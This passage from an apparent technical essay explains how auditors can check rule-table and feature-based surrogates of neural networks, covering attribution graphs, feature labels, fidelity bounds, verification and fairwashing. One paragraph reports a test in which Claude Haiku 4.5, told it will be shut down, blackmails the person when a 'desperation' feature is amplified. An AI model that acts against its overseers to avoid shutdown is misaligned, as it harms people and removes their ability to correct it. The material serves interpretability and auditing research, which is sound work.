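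The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out the easy tokens probably lowered the score, and leaving out the original's mistakes may have raised it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, still gives a figure of about 50%.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local" replacement model. They fix the attention patterns at their values in the original network and add back the transcoder's errors. The local model's output therefore always matches the original's exactly. This match is not evidence of fidelity, because adding back the errors would produce it even with a useless transcoder.

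### One graph for one prompt

The local model yields an "attribution graph" of how the network produced one token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the errors. An edge from feature s to feature t has the value aₛwₛₜ, where aₛ is the activity of s and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature is active if this sum exceeds a threshold.

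In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The intermediate variable here is one that people can name, the state, although an algorithm found it.

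Each edge in the diagram is a contribution to a sum, not a condition, although the diagram looks like a chain of rules. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 5 from Texas, 4 from "say a capital" and 1 from an error node. If its threshold is 7, it needs both features, as in the rule IF the state is Texas AND the question asks for a capital. If its threshold is 3, either feature is enough, so the rule has OR in place of AND, even though the arrows in the diagram are the same.

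A weighted sum can also express less than a rule table. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a single feature can't detect that two numbers add up to 5. The weighted sums for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same combined total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if the first two exceed the threshold, at least one of the others must too. A rule table could list the correct pairs. The network needs intermediate features that each cover part of the addition table, and each is another variable for the reader to interpret.

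The graph also holds for only one prompt. Another prompt produces different attention patterns, which change the weights, and activates different features. Features that stayed inactive do not appear in the graph, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku, for instance, has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when a question mentions a well-known person. To explain an invented answer, a reader has to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph does not normally include them. A complete rule table has rows for the cases where a variable is off.

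Error nodes have no counterpart in a rule table. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so the reader can't trace them any further. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, only 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt, and the rest to error nodes.

### How much of the computation the graphs cover

Unpruned graphs can have millions of edges, so a program removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. The result often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues give four versions of the same graph. Completeness is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from nodes in the graph and not from errors or deleted nodes:

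| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Even the smallest version has more than five times the largest number of unfamiliar terms tested in the reading experiments, and it omits 42% of that input. The published diagrams are smaller still because the researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes" such as "Texas". No automatic grouping method they tried was good enough. They chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these simplified, readable diagrams explain, since the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts.

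Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the network's mechanisms.

Some of the failures occur on inputs that would interest an auditor. In one test, a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the graph did not show what triggered the refusal. In another, Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph showed that Haiku chose B because a feature marked B as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on attention, which the method takes as given.

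A later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, added a way to break down attention as well. The tools are now also available outside Anthropic. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer on the small model Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight graphics processors. Its graphs reach a completeness of about 0.95, and about 0.8 of the influence is traceable to the prompt. These scores are higher than Anthropic's, but they come from different models and prompts, and they don't measure how often the full replacement model gives the right answer.

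### Whether a label fits its feature

To label a feature, researchers read the passages in which it is most active and look at which output tokens it makes more likely. A language model can write labels from the same material, although Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable. To score a label, researchers commonly have a language model use it to predict how active the feature will be in new text, then correlate the predictions with the actual activity. This resembles the earlier test of whether people can predict a variable's value from its name.

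The choice of test passages can inflate such scores. Friedman and colleagues note that their own tests, which compare a feature's strongest examples with random text, favour descriptions that are too broad, because random text rarely includes similar passages in which the feature is inactive. A label such as "vehicles" could score well for a feature that is active only for cars.

Arithmetic allows a stricter check of feature labels, because researchers can plot a feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found many mistakes in labels they had written from text examples. They had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it was active only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. It would be inactive for 27 + 48, even though that sum also ends in 5. They expect labels to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the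 subtle differences between kinds of refusal.

A label can also describe a role that several features share. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, although many features seemed to mean "say 'during'". Some features also have odd gaps. For example, a feature for American cities excludes New York and Los Angeles because more specific features cover them.

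For an audit, it matters more whether a label indicates what a feature does to the output. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are active on "green" when someone asks for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer to "red", but suppressing the other has no effect. The second feature concerns numerical colour codes, and suppressing it does change the answer when the question asks for the code for green.

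The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, each with only one that changed the answer to a given prompt, and asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Passages where it is most active | 0.457 |
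| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Passages, plus the features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The material people usually use to write labels was thus barely better than guessing. Even with all three kinds of information, the score of 0.355 is equivalent to ranking the right feature between second and third in a group of five. Ten groups are too few for precise estimates, and the researchers made the task hard by choosing features that look alike. But an auditor searching for "the feature responsible for refusals" would also have to choose between similar candidates.

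### Whether the features reappear

A feature may also depend on the dictionary's size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a unique and complete list of basic features. They found that small dictionaries are incomplete, and that features from a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. Two auditors who chose different sizes could therefore describe the same network in different terms. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a size that suits the task, and don't conclude that the features are useless.

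Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept the size fixed and changed only the random starting values. They trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, and counted the features that had a close match in the other run:

| Features in the dictionary | Features with a match | Share of the dictionary | Share of all feature activity |
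|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

When the researchers trained the largest dictionary again, 98% of its features had no close match. Many of the features that reappeared were copies of single neurons. The layer has 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activity are counted separately, which is close to the 22,000 features that reappeared. In one type of transcoder, many of the features that did not reappear had stayed close to their random starting values. The matching criterion is strict, so some features without a close match may have had looser counterparts.

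Labels can mislead, because a feature that depends heavily on its random starting value can still be active on passages with an obvious theme. One control is to train a dictionary on a network whose weights are random. If that dictionary's features get equally good labels, the labels reflect patterns in the text rather than something the network has learned.

The result also makes it uncertain again whether the dictionaries are necessary. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders reproduce a network's outputs better than its most active neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this, but when they applied one trained correction to the neurons' combined output, the neurons came closer to the original network's predictions than the transcoders did. Transcoders still reproduced the layer's activity better and were much better at detecting specific concepts. In a test of 1,500 two-word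 phrases, the selected transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the selected neuron almost never was.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used neurons directly to explain how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They picked the neurons with the most influence on the choice of verb, set all the others to their average activity, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of it. This method has no reconstruction error because the neurons are part of the network itself.

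A table that uses a named quantity, however, needs only two rows to describe the same behaviour: IF the subject is singular THEN use "is", and IF the subject is plural THEN use "are". Knowing which 200 neurons are involved is useful for changing the network's behaviour, but an auditor would want one variable called "number of the subject" and evidence that the neurons together compute it.

### Rules for attention features

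Friedman and colleagues come closest to extracting a rule table from a language model. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. An attention head is a part of an attention layer that determines which earlier tokens to use. The researchers then described each output feature with rules about the head's input features. A typical rule is IF "If" occurred earlier AND the current token is "then" THEN the feature is active.

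To find the rules for an output feature, their program does the following:

1. It scores every input feature by how strongly it promotes the output feature when the head attends to it, and keeps the best 100.
2. For each of these, it finds the 100 input features on the current token that draw the most attention to it, which gives 10,000 pairs.
3. It ranks the pairs by their weights or by their effect on a small set of examples, and turns the best ones into rules joined by "or".

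About 100 such rules describe most features well, according to Friedman and colleagues. Features in later layers need more rules, and the rules fit them less closely. Some features also depend on the absence of a word. One is active at the end of web addresses unless "twitter" occurs in them, because that word draws attention away from the part that would activate the feature. Even in the first layer, more than a quarter of the features follow rules of this kind. A reader who looked only at passages where the feature is active would have no reason to suspect the exception. A few features depend on counts, such as how often "games" has occurred.

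These are real IF-THEN rules, and unlike an attribution graph, they apply to any prompt. But there are far too many for a person to audit. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and each head's dictionary has 2,048 features, so 100 rules per feature would come to about 29 million rules, compared with about 124 million weights in the network. The rules also omit the MLP layers, and their conditions refer directly to words only in the first layer. In later layers, the conditions are learned features.

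The tests also don't measure how accurate the rules are when chained across layers. Friedman and colleagues tested one feature at a time, using the network's actual activity as input, so mistakes in one layer could not affect the next. They counted a feature only as active or inactive, and compared its strongest examples with random ones. Measuring how well the rules imitate GPT-2 would require running them together in place of the attention layers and comparing the predicted words with GPT-2's own.

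### Training a network with few connections

Another option is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. These models are not surrogates, because they learned from code rather than from another network's answers.

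The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average activity. These parts, called circuits, had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models of similar ability.

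The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. A reader could write this as a chain of two small tables, and almost anyone would give the intermediate variables the same names.

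A second circuit decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It has 7 nodes and 4 connections, and estimates how deeply the list is nested from the average number of opening brackets per token. Understanding this intermediate variable led the researchers to the kind of fault an auditor hopes to find. They realised that the circuit should fail on long lists, because additional items lower the average. When they tested the complete network, it did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

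That variable carries its information in its size, which the next step uses but a label such as "inside a list" leaves out. Leakage in concept models is a similar problem. The neurons and channels in these circuits also connect to the rest of the network. Those in the quotation circuit have 41 connections in total, and the circuit uses nine. Only some of these neurons and channels keep the same meaning across all the training data. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary networks.

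The main obstacle is the computation and labor required. According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and are hard to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing readability. The researchers took about a day to interpret each of three circuits by hand, and they had chosen those three because the circuits looked simple.

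The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing network to explain it, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back to the existing network, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary, but a sparse model trained this way would be a surrogate with small circuits, which neither transcoders nor attention rules have provided.

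### What an auditor would have to read

The amount an auditor must read to explain a single answer grows with the answer's length, because each graph covers one token. An answer of 200 tokens needs 200 graphs, which at 55 nodes each would have 11,000 nodes in total, though many features would recur. The auditor would have to decide which tokens matter before seeing any graph.

Checking a general property requires connections that hold for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found these hard to interpret, because features that are never active together can still have strong connections. They had more success when they kept only the features involved in adding two numbers below 100, though that still left 2,931 features for the 18-layer model. The network estimates the rough size of the sum and works out its last digit in parallel. A person could write the same addition more briefly as a chain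 of two tables, one with 100 rows for the units and one with 200 for the tens and the carry, but that would describe a different procedure, so an auditor has to read the longer description.

Researchers who use these features mostly defend them as a way to find hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope and treat their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a full account of the model. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool.

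In one example audit from the May issue, researchers had found several features related to desperation and wanted to know which could cause harmful behaviour. In their test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that someone is about to shut it down and can blackmail that person, which it normally refuses to do. Only one of the features had connections that suggested acting on desperation and not just discussing it. When the researchers increased that feature's activity, the model blackmailed the person. None of the other features had this effect. The labels and connections reduced the number of features to consider, but the researchers needed an experiment on the network to establish what the feature does.

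## Checking the surrogate against the network

A surrogate's fidelity on a set of test cases estimates how often it will match the network on other cases from the same source. It does not show where the two disagree or how they behave on other kinds of input.

### What a fidelity figure establishes

Suppose a surrogate and a network agree on all n test cases, drawn at random from a large population. If they disagreed on a share p of that population, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. So 300 agreements in 300 cases support a disagreement rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases, again with no disagreements.

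If k cases disagree, the bound is the largest p at which k or fewer disagreements would still have a 5% chance. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use this calculation to compare a network with a surrogate. For 1,000 cases, it gives:

| Disagreements | Measured fidelity | Fidelity supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.70% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.53% |
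| 5 | 99.5% | 98.95% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 98.31% |

The calculation uses the network's answers but not the true ones, so an auditor can run it on cases whose outcome nobody knows yet. Bazinet and colleagues used it to show that compressing two language models to 4 bits per weight changed their answers on at most about 2% of cases.

The 0.30% bound holds only if the builder did not use the test cases to fit or choose the surrogate. If the builder tests 100 surrogates on the same 1,000 cases and picks the best, a perfect score supports only a disagreement rate below 0.76%, because the best of 100 is more likely to have done well by luck. Bazinet and colleagues loosen their bound in a similar way when they train the surrogate on the same cases they use to measure disagreement.

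Even a valid bound describes only the average. ECLAIRE's rules matched the network on 94.6% of cases in the MiniBooNE particle data. At that rate, they would differ from the network on about 7,000 of the data set's 130,065 cases. If all of these were in a region containing 6% of the data, the rules would match the network on only a tenth of the cases there. A general sample also contains too few cases from a rare group to rule this out. If 1% of patients have a condition, a random sample of 1,000 includes about ten of them, and agreement on all ten would rule out only disagreement rates above 26% for that group.

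### Familiar and unfamiliar data

A simplified model can match a network almost perfectly on familiar data and still misrepresent how the network handles new data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with simplified copies of small transformers, not rule tables. The transformers had learned to close brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep.

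To close a bracket, the network has to find the one that is still open, which it does by comparing lists of numbers. The researchers made a simplified copy of the network by reducing these lists to a few dimensions. With only four dimensions, the copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the copy often differed from it. An auditor who studied the copy would have expected failures that the network does not have.

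Another simplification, which made the network attend only to the single bracket with the highest score, erred in the opposite direction. This simplified copy matched the original on new arrangements, but on sequences with deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% right. A match on one kind of new data therefore didn't guarantee a match on another.

The researchers then trained larger models on Java code. Simplified copies matched these models less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference to the match. The gap between languages was largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. When the researchers simplified one attention head, the copy and the original model agreed on 75% of such words in Java and as few as 61% in the other languages.

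Friedman and colleagues suggest that the copies kept the network's strongest patterns, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer ones that matter mainly in new situations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates such a loss in a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which the network's internal activity varied most, they could still read the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one was no better than guessing until they kept at least four directions.

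An intermediate variable with three labels simplifies the network in a similar way. An algorithm that fits it to typical cases keeps the distinctions that often matter but may merge those that rarely do. Fitting it to more varied cases could help, as Friedman and colleagues expect for some of their own copies. They studied small models and simplified one component at a time, so the size of the effect in a complete chain is unknown. As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists the general problem as unsolved, including whether researchers who find no mechanism for deception in a simplified copy can conclude that the original has none.

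A surrogate with high fidelity can also miss what makes a network better than a simple model. Eshbaugh concludes that this happened with the linear surrogate for insurance costs, which imitated the network closely but predicted the costs much less well. In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of incomes, and tested it and its linear surrogate on all incomes:

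| Incomes | Fidelity (R²) | Network's prediction error | Surrogate's prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the lowest tenth of incomes, the surrogate matches the network poorly, and an average over all incomes would partly hide this. In the highest tenth, fidelity is the same as in the middle, but the network's error is almost twice as large, and the surrogate predicts prices better than the network does. An auditor can't detect this from fidelity alone and has to measure accuracy as well.

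### Searching for disagreements

The easiest additional check is to search for disagreements between the surrogate and the network directly. If a fault affects one case in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 random cases for a 95% chance of finding it, and a directed search can be much quicker. For example, if a rule tests whether blood pressure is above 140, the auditor can run both models at 139 and 141 with many settings of the other inputs, because the network may change its answer at a different value or not at all. After finding a disagreement, the auditor can change one input at a time to see how far the disagreement extends.

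Each disagreement found is certain and needs no statistics, but a search that finds none establishes little. Tests by region and subgroup give a bound for each group but need more cases. The auditor should choose the groups before seeing any results. Useful groups include people with a protected characteristic, cases with an extreme value of some input, and cases that reach each row of the last table. Averages mislead here because, as *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains, a single model fitted to a mixed population tends to follow the largest group, and may fit none of the groups if several are equally large.

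To show with 95% confidence that the surrogate disagrees with the network on less than 1% of cases in one group, an auditor needs about 300 cases from that group with no disagreements. To show this for 20 groups with 95% confidence in all 20 results together, the auditor needs about 600 such cases per group, or 12,000 in total. Most networks can process that many easily, but a small group may not have 600 real members. Artificial cases can fill the gap only if they are realistic.

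### Keeping only what the rule names

A surrogate can match the network's answers for the wrong reasons. To test the reasons, researchers intervene in the network and check whether it reacts as the surrogate predicts. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, did this for three networks that read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. They call a rule a faithful surrogate if it meets four criteria:

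- its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's;
- its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the network's;
- its answers agree with the network's at a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8;
- it survives an intervention that keeps only the parts of the network that the rule names.

Cohen's kappa is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the share of cases on which the surrogate and the network agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. A surrogate that always outputs "healthy" has a kappa of 0, even if its fidelity is high.

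For TabPFNv2, the rule is a vote in which each labelled row has a weight taken from the network's ninth layer, and the new row receives the label with the largest total weight. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the network's internal descriptions of the rows in each class and picks the class whose average is closest to the new row's description. The rules met the joint criterion on 40 of 49 data sets for TabPFNv2 and 43 for TabICLv2. The best rule for the third network, Mitra, was also a vote, but it was 4.5 points less accurate than the network, so the researchers do not count it as faithful.

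The verdict depends on how the thresholds are applied. Averaged over all 49 data sets, the vote for TabPFNv2 was 5.0 points less accurate than the network, a larger gap than Mitra's. The vote still passes on most data sets because the shortfall is concentrated in a minority of them. Its correlation with the network also fell as the number of classes rose, from 0.93 with two classes to 0.80 with ten. An auditor should therefore check the result for the relevant data set rather than the number of passes.

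The interventions provide information that fidelity can't. When Biloš and colleagues made the ninth layer of TabPFNv2 weight all rows equally, the network's accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always giving the most common label. So the network needs the weights that the rule uses. This does not prove that the weights are sufficient, and the researchers note that later steps may contribute when there are many classes. They also swapped the rules between TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, which are about equally accurate, and each network's rule lost 33 to 40 points when applied to the other network.

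These rules are short, but nobody could apply them by hand because their weights and descriptions come from inside the network. The same kind of test works for a chain of rule tables. If an intermediate variable is supposed to be family income, an auditor can move $5,000 from wages to benefits and run the network again. The total is unchanged, so the network's output should be too, unless wages or benefits also enter the chain elsewhere. This test needs only query access. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating every explanation as a surrogate that has to answer a stated range of queries, including interventions. The 3/n rule then also applies to interventions, again only to those drawn in the same way as the ones tested.

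### Proof for every input

The strictest check is a proof that the surrogate and the network agree on every possible input. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding an input to which two ReLU networks assign different classes is NP-complete. Running both networks is enough to confirm a proposed disagreement, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves the same for finding an input on which two networks' numerical outputs differ by more than a set amount.

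Checking a surrogate against the network is hard even when the surrogate is simple. The simplest surrogate has one rule, such as "always healthy". Proving that it matches the network means proving that the network never outputs "ill", and deciding whether a counterexample to such a claim exists is NP-complete.

The hidden units make checking difficult. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and outputs zero when off. For any given pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear formula and easy to check, but a network with 48 hidden units, like the one NeuroRule explains, has up to 2⁴⁸ patterns, about 280 trillion. Verification programs avoid listing them by calculating the range of each unit's sum over many inputs at once. If the sum is always positive or always negative, the unit's state is fixed for those inputs. For the remaining "unstable" units, the program must consider both states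 or use an approximation.

Approximate ranges are often too wide. Suppose the network and the surrogate both output x, and x lies between −1 and 1. A program that calculates the two ranges separately finds that each output lies between −1 and 1, so it can't exclude a difference of 2, although the true difference is always zero. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Teuber and colleagues avoid some of this error by tracking the difference between two networks layer by layer. When they compared networks that sort particle collisions at CERN with pruned versions of the same networks, their method was typically over 300 times as fast as a leading verifier. But it works best when the two networks have similar weights, and a rule table has no layers to match with the network's. The method also didn't help with proving that two networks always choose the same class, so the researchers proposed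 a property that is easier to prove and takes the network's confidence into account.

Verification programs are still improving. *SART* (2026) describes a way to encode unstable units with an average of less than one yes-or-no variable per unit. A verifier that uses this encoding had up to 22%, 53% and 40% fewer timeouts than three established programs, but it still timed out in some cases.

Another option is to build a surrogate that is exact from the start. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes how to rewrite a ReLU network that controls a machine as a decision tree with identical outputs. The tree tests whether each relevant unit is on, and leaves out branches that no input can reach. But each test compares a weighted sum of the inputs with zero, which is much harder to read than "blood pressure is high".

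The auditor can also accept less than complete equality between the surrogate and the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* suggests requiring equality only for plausible inputs, such as those in regions that contain data. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) instead calculates how likely a network and a surrogate are to agree when inputs follow a known distribution. Its small experiment used a surrogate of eight decision trees and narrow neighbourhoods around individual inputs.

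### Surrogates chosen to mislead

So far the builder has been honest. A company that fears an audit could instead look for a surrogate that makes its model seem fairer than it is. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, built a program, LaundryML, to show that this is possible. It searches for lists of IF-THEN rules that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules,

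where unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable answers. A larger β produces rules that look fairer, and a larger λ produces shorter lists.

The researchers trained a random forest, a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined, to predict from census data whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Its rate of favourable answers differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. LaundryML produced 50 rule lists for each of 12 settings. Among the lists with less than half the forest's unfairness, the researchers picked the most faithful. It agreed with the forest on 90.8% of cases, but its gap between men and women was only 5.8 points. A separate auditing program ranked sex as the second most important input to the forest and the least important input to the rules. On data about reoffending, the chosen list had a gap of 8 points between racial groups,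 compared with 17 for the original model, but it agreed with that model on only 74.8% of cases. The method also worked on a neural network trained on the census data.

A surrogate with high fidelity can still misstate the gap between two groups by a wide margin. If the groups are equally large and the surrogate disagrees with the model on a share d of all cases, its gap can differ from the model's by up to 2d. At a fidelity of 90.8%, that is 18.4 percentage points, more than the gap in the census example. When one group makes up a tenth of the population, a surrogate with 95% fidelity could misstate the gap by 50 points if all its disagreements were in that group.

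Testing on new cases does not reliably reveal that a surrogate is misleading. In the 2019 experiments, fidelity was slightly lower outside the group of people for whom the researchers had built the explanation. But in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that misleading surrogates can remain convincing on new cases and transfer to other models. They propose measuring the range of unfairness among all surrogates with high fidelity. If that range is wide, a fair surrogate is weak evidence that the model is fair.

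An outside auditor should therefore demand query access to the deployed network, not just a copy or a table of its past answers. The auditor can then measure how differently the network treats two groups by running it on members of both and comparing the results, without using the surrogate. The auditor should also choose the test cases and keep them secret until the builder has handed over the final surrogate.

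An auditor can test the method that produced the surrogate by having faults planted in copies of the network. Someone trains several copies for the auditor, some with a known fault, such as ignoring high blood pressure in patients over 80. The surrogate's builder applies the same extraction method to every copy without knowing which ones are faulty, and the auditor checks whether the fault appears in the rules. This test is useful because a surrogate can miss a fault affecting 1% of cases and still have a fidelity of 99%. It does not show whether a person reading the rules would notice the fault, and planted faults may be easier to extract than those that arise in ordinary training.

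### Checking one chain, table by table

Consider again the chain that predicts a patient's risk from blood pressure, cholesterol, age and smoking. Suppose the network's answers follow its three tables exactly, but the builder's surrogate has one wrong entry in each. Each cell lists the surrogate's results for low, medium and high values of the table's second variable, with the correct result in brackets where it is wrong:

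| First variable | y₁ from blood pressure and cholesterol | y₂ from y₁ and age | Risk from y₂ and smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | low, low, medium | low, low, medium | low, medium, medium |
| Medium | low, medium, medium | low, high (medium), high | low (medium), medium, high |
| High | high (medium), high, high | medium, high, high | medium, high, high |

The auditor can check this surrogate in five steps:

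1. **Check the labels.** Run the network on different values with the same label, such as blood pressures of 150 and 180 if both count as "high". If its answers differ, the labels are too coarse.
2. **Check the first table.** Take two combinations of blood pressure and cholesterol with the same y₁, and run the network on both with the same age and smoking. The surrogate gives y₁ as high for high blood pressure with either low or high cholesterol. For young light smokers, the network predicts a low risk in one case and a medium risk in the other, so the table has wrongly merged them.
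3. **Check the second table.** Do the same for combinations of the first three inputs with the same y₂. The surrogate makes y₂ high both when all three are medium and when all three are high, but for medium smokers the network predicts a medium risk in one case and a high risk in the other.
4. **Check the last table.** Compare its entries with the network's answers. Once the auditor has corrected the first two tables, nine combinations lead to medium y₂ and low smoking. The network predicts a medium risk for all nine, where the surrogate predicts a low one.
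5. **Check the whole chain.** Measure fidelity on new cases, overall and for each group, and repeat this with fresh cases after any correction.

With three labels per input, 81 runs cover every combination needed for the middle steps. Ten inputs would take 59,049 runs, which is still feasible for most networks. The auditor would need more runs, though, to cover the different values within each label.

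The last step can't replace the others, because errors in different tables can hide each other:

| Wrong entries in the surrogate | Combinations with a wrong risk, out of 81 |
|---|---|
| First table only | 3 |
| Second table only | 4 |
| Last table only | 9 |
| All three tables | 10 |
| First and last tables, after correcting the second | 10 |

Correcting the second table does not change the total number of wrong answers. It removes three for medium smokers but exposes three for light smokers that the error had masked. An auditor who looked only at overall fidelity, which is 87.7% in both cases, would see no benefit from the correction.

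Later tables can also absorb errors. The wrong entry in the first table gives the wrong y₁ for nine of the 81 combinations, but by itself changes the final risk in only three. How fast errors accumulate in a longer chain depends on how often this happens. Suppose each table in a serial chain adds a new error in 3% of cases, and a wrong value that reaches a table makes its output wrong with a fixed probability. If errors are independent and never cancel, the fidelity of the whole chain is:

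| Tables in the chain | Every error passes through | 80% pass through each table | 50% pass through each table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 91.3% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| 9 | 76.0% | 88.0% | 94.2% |
| 24 | 48.1% | 86.6% | 94.2% |

When a fuzzy chain passes numbers from one table to the next, each table can amplify the errors it receives as well as add its own. If each table adds an error of up to 0.001 and can double any error it receives, the error after nine tables can reach 0.511, which is enough to turn "low" into "medium" when the labels are one unit apart. If each table at least halves the errors it receives, the total stays below 0.002.

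Accumulated errors may partly explain why DeepRED and REM-D matched the MiniBooNE network less closely than ECLAIRE did. But Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also pruned both methods heavily, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

To measure how often an error in an intermediate variable affects the final answer, a builder can change the variable by one label in many cases and count how often the answer changes. If it nearly always does, each table in a chain of nine must be right in 99.4% of cases for the chain to reach 95% overall fidelity.
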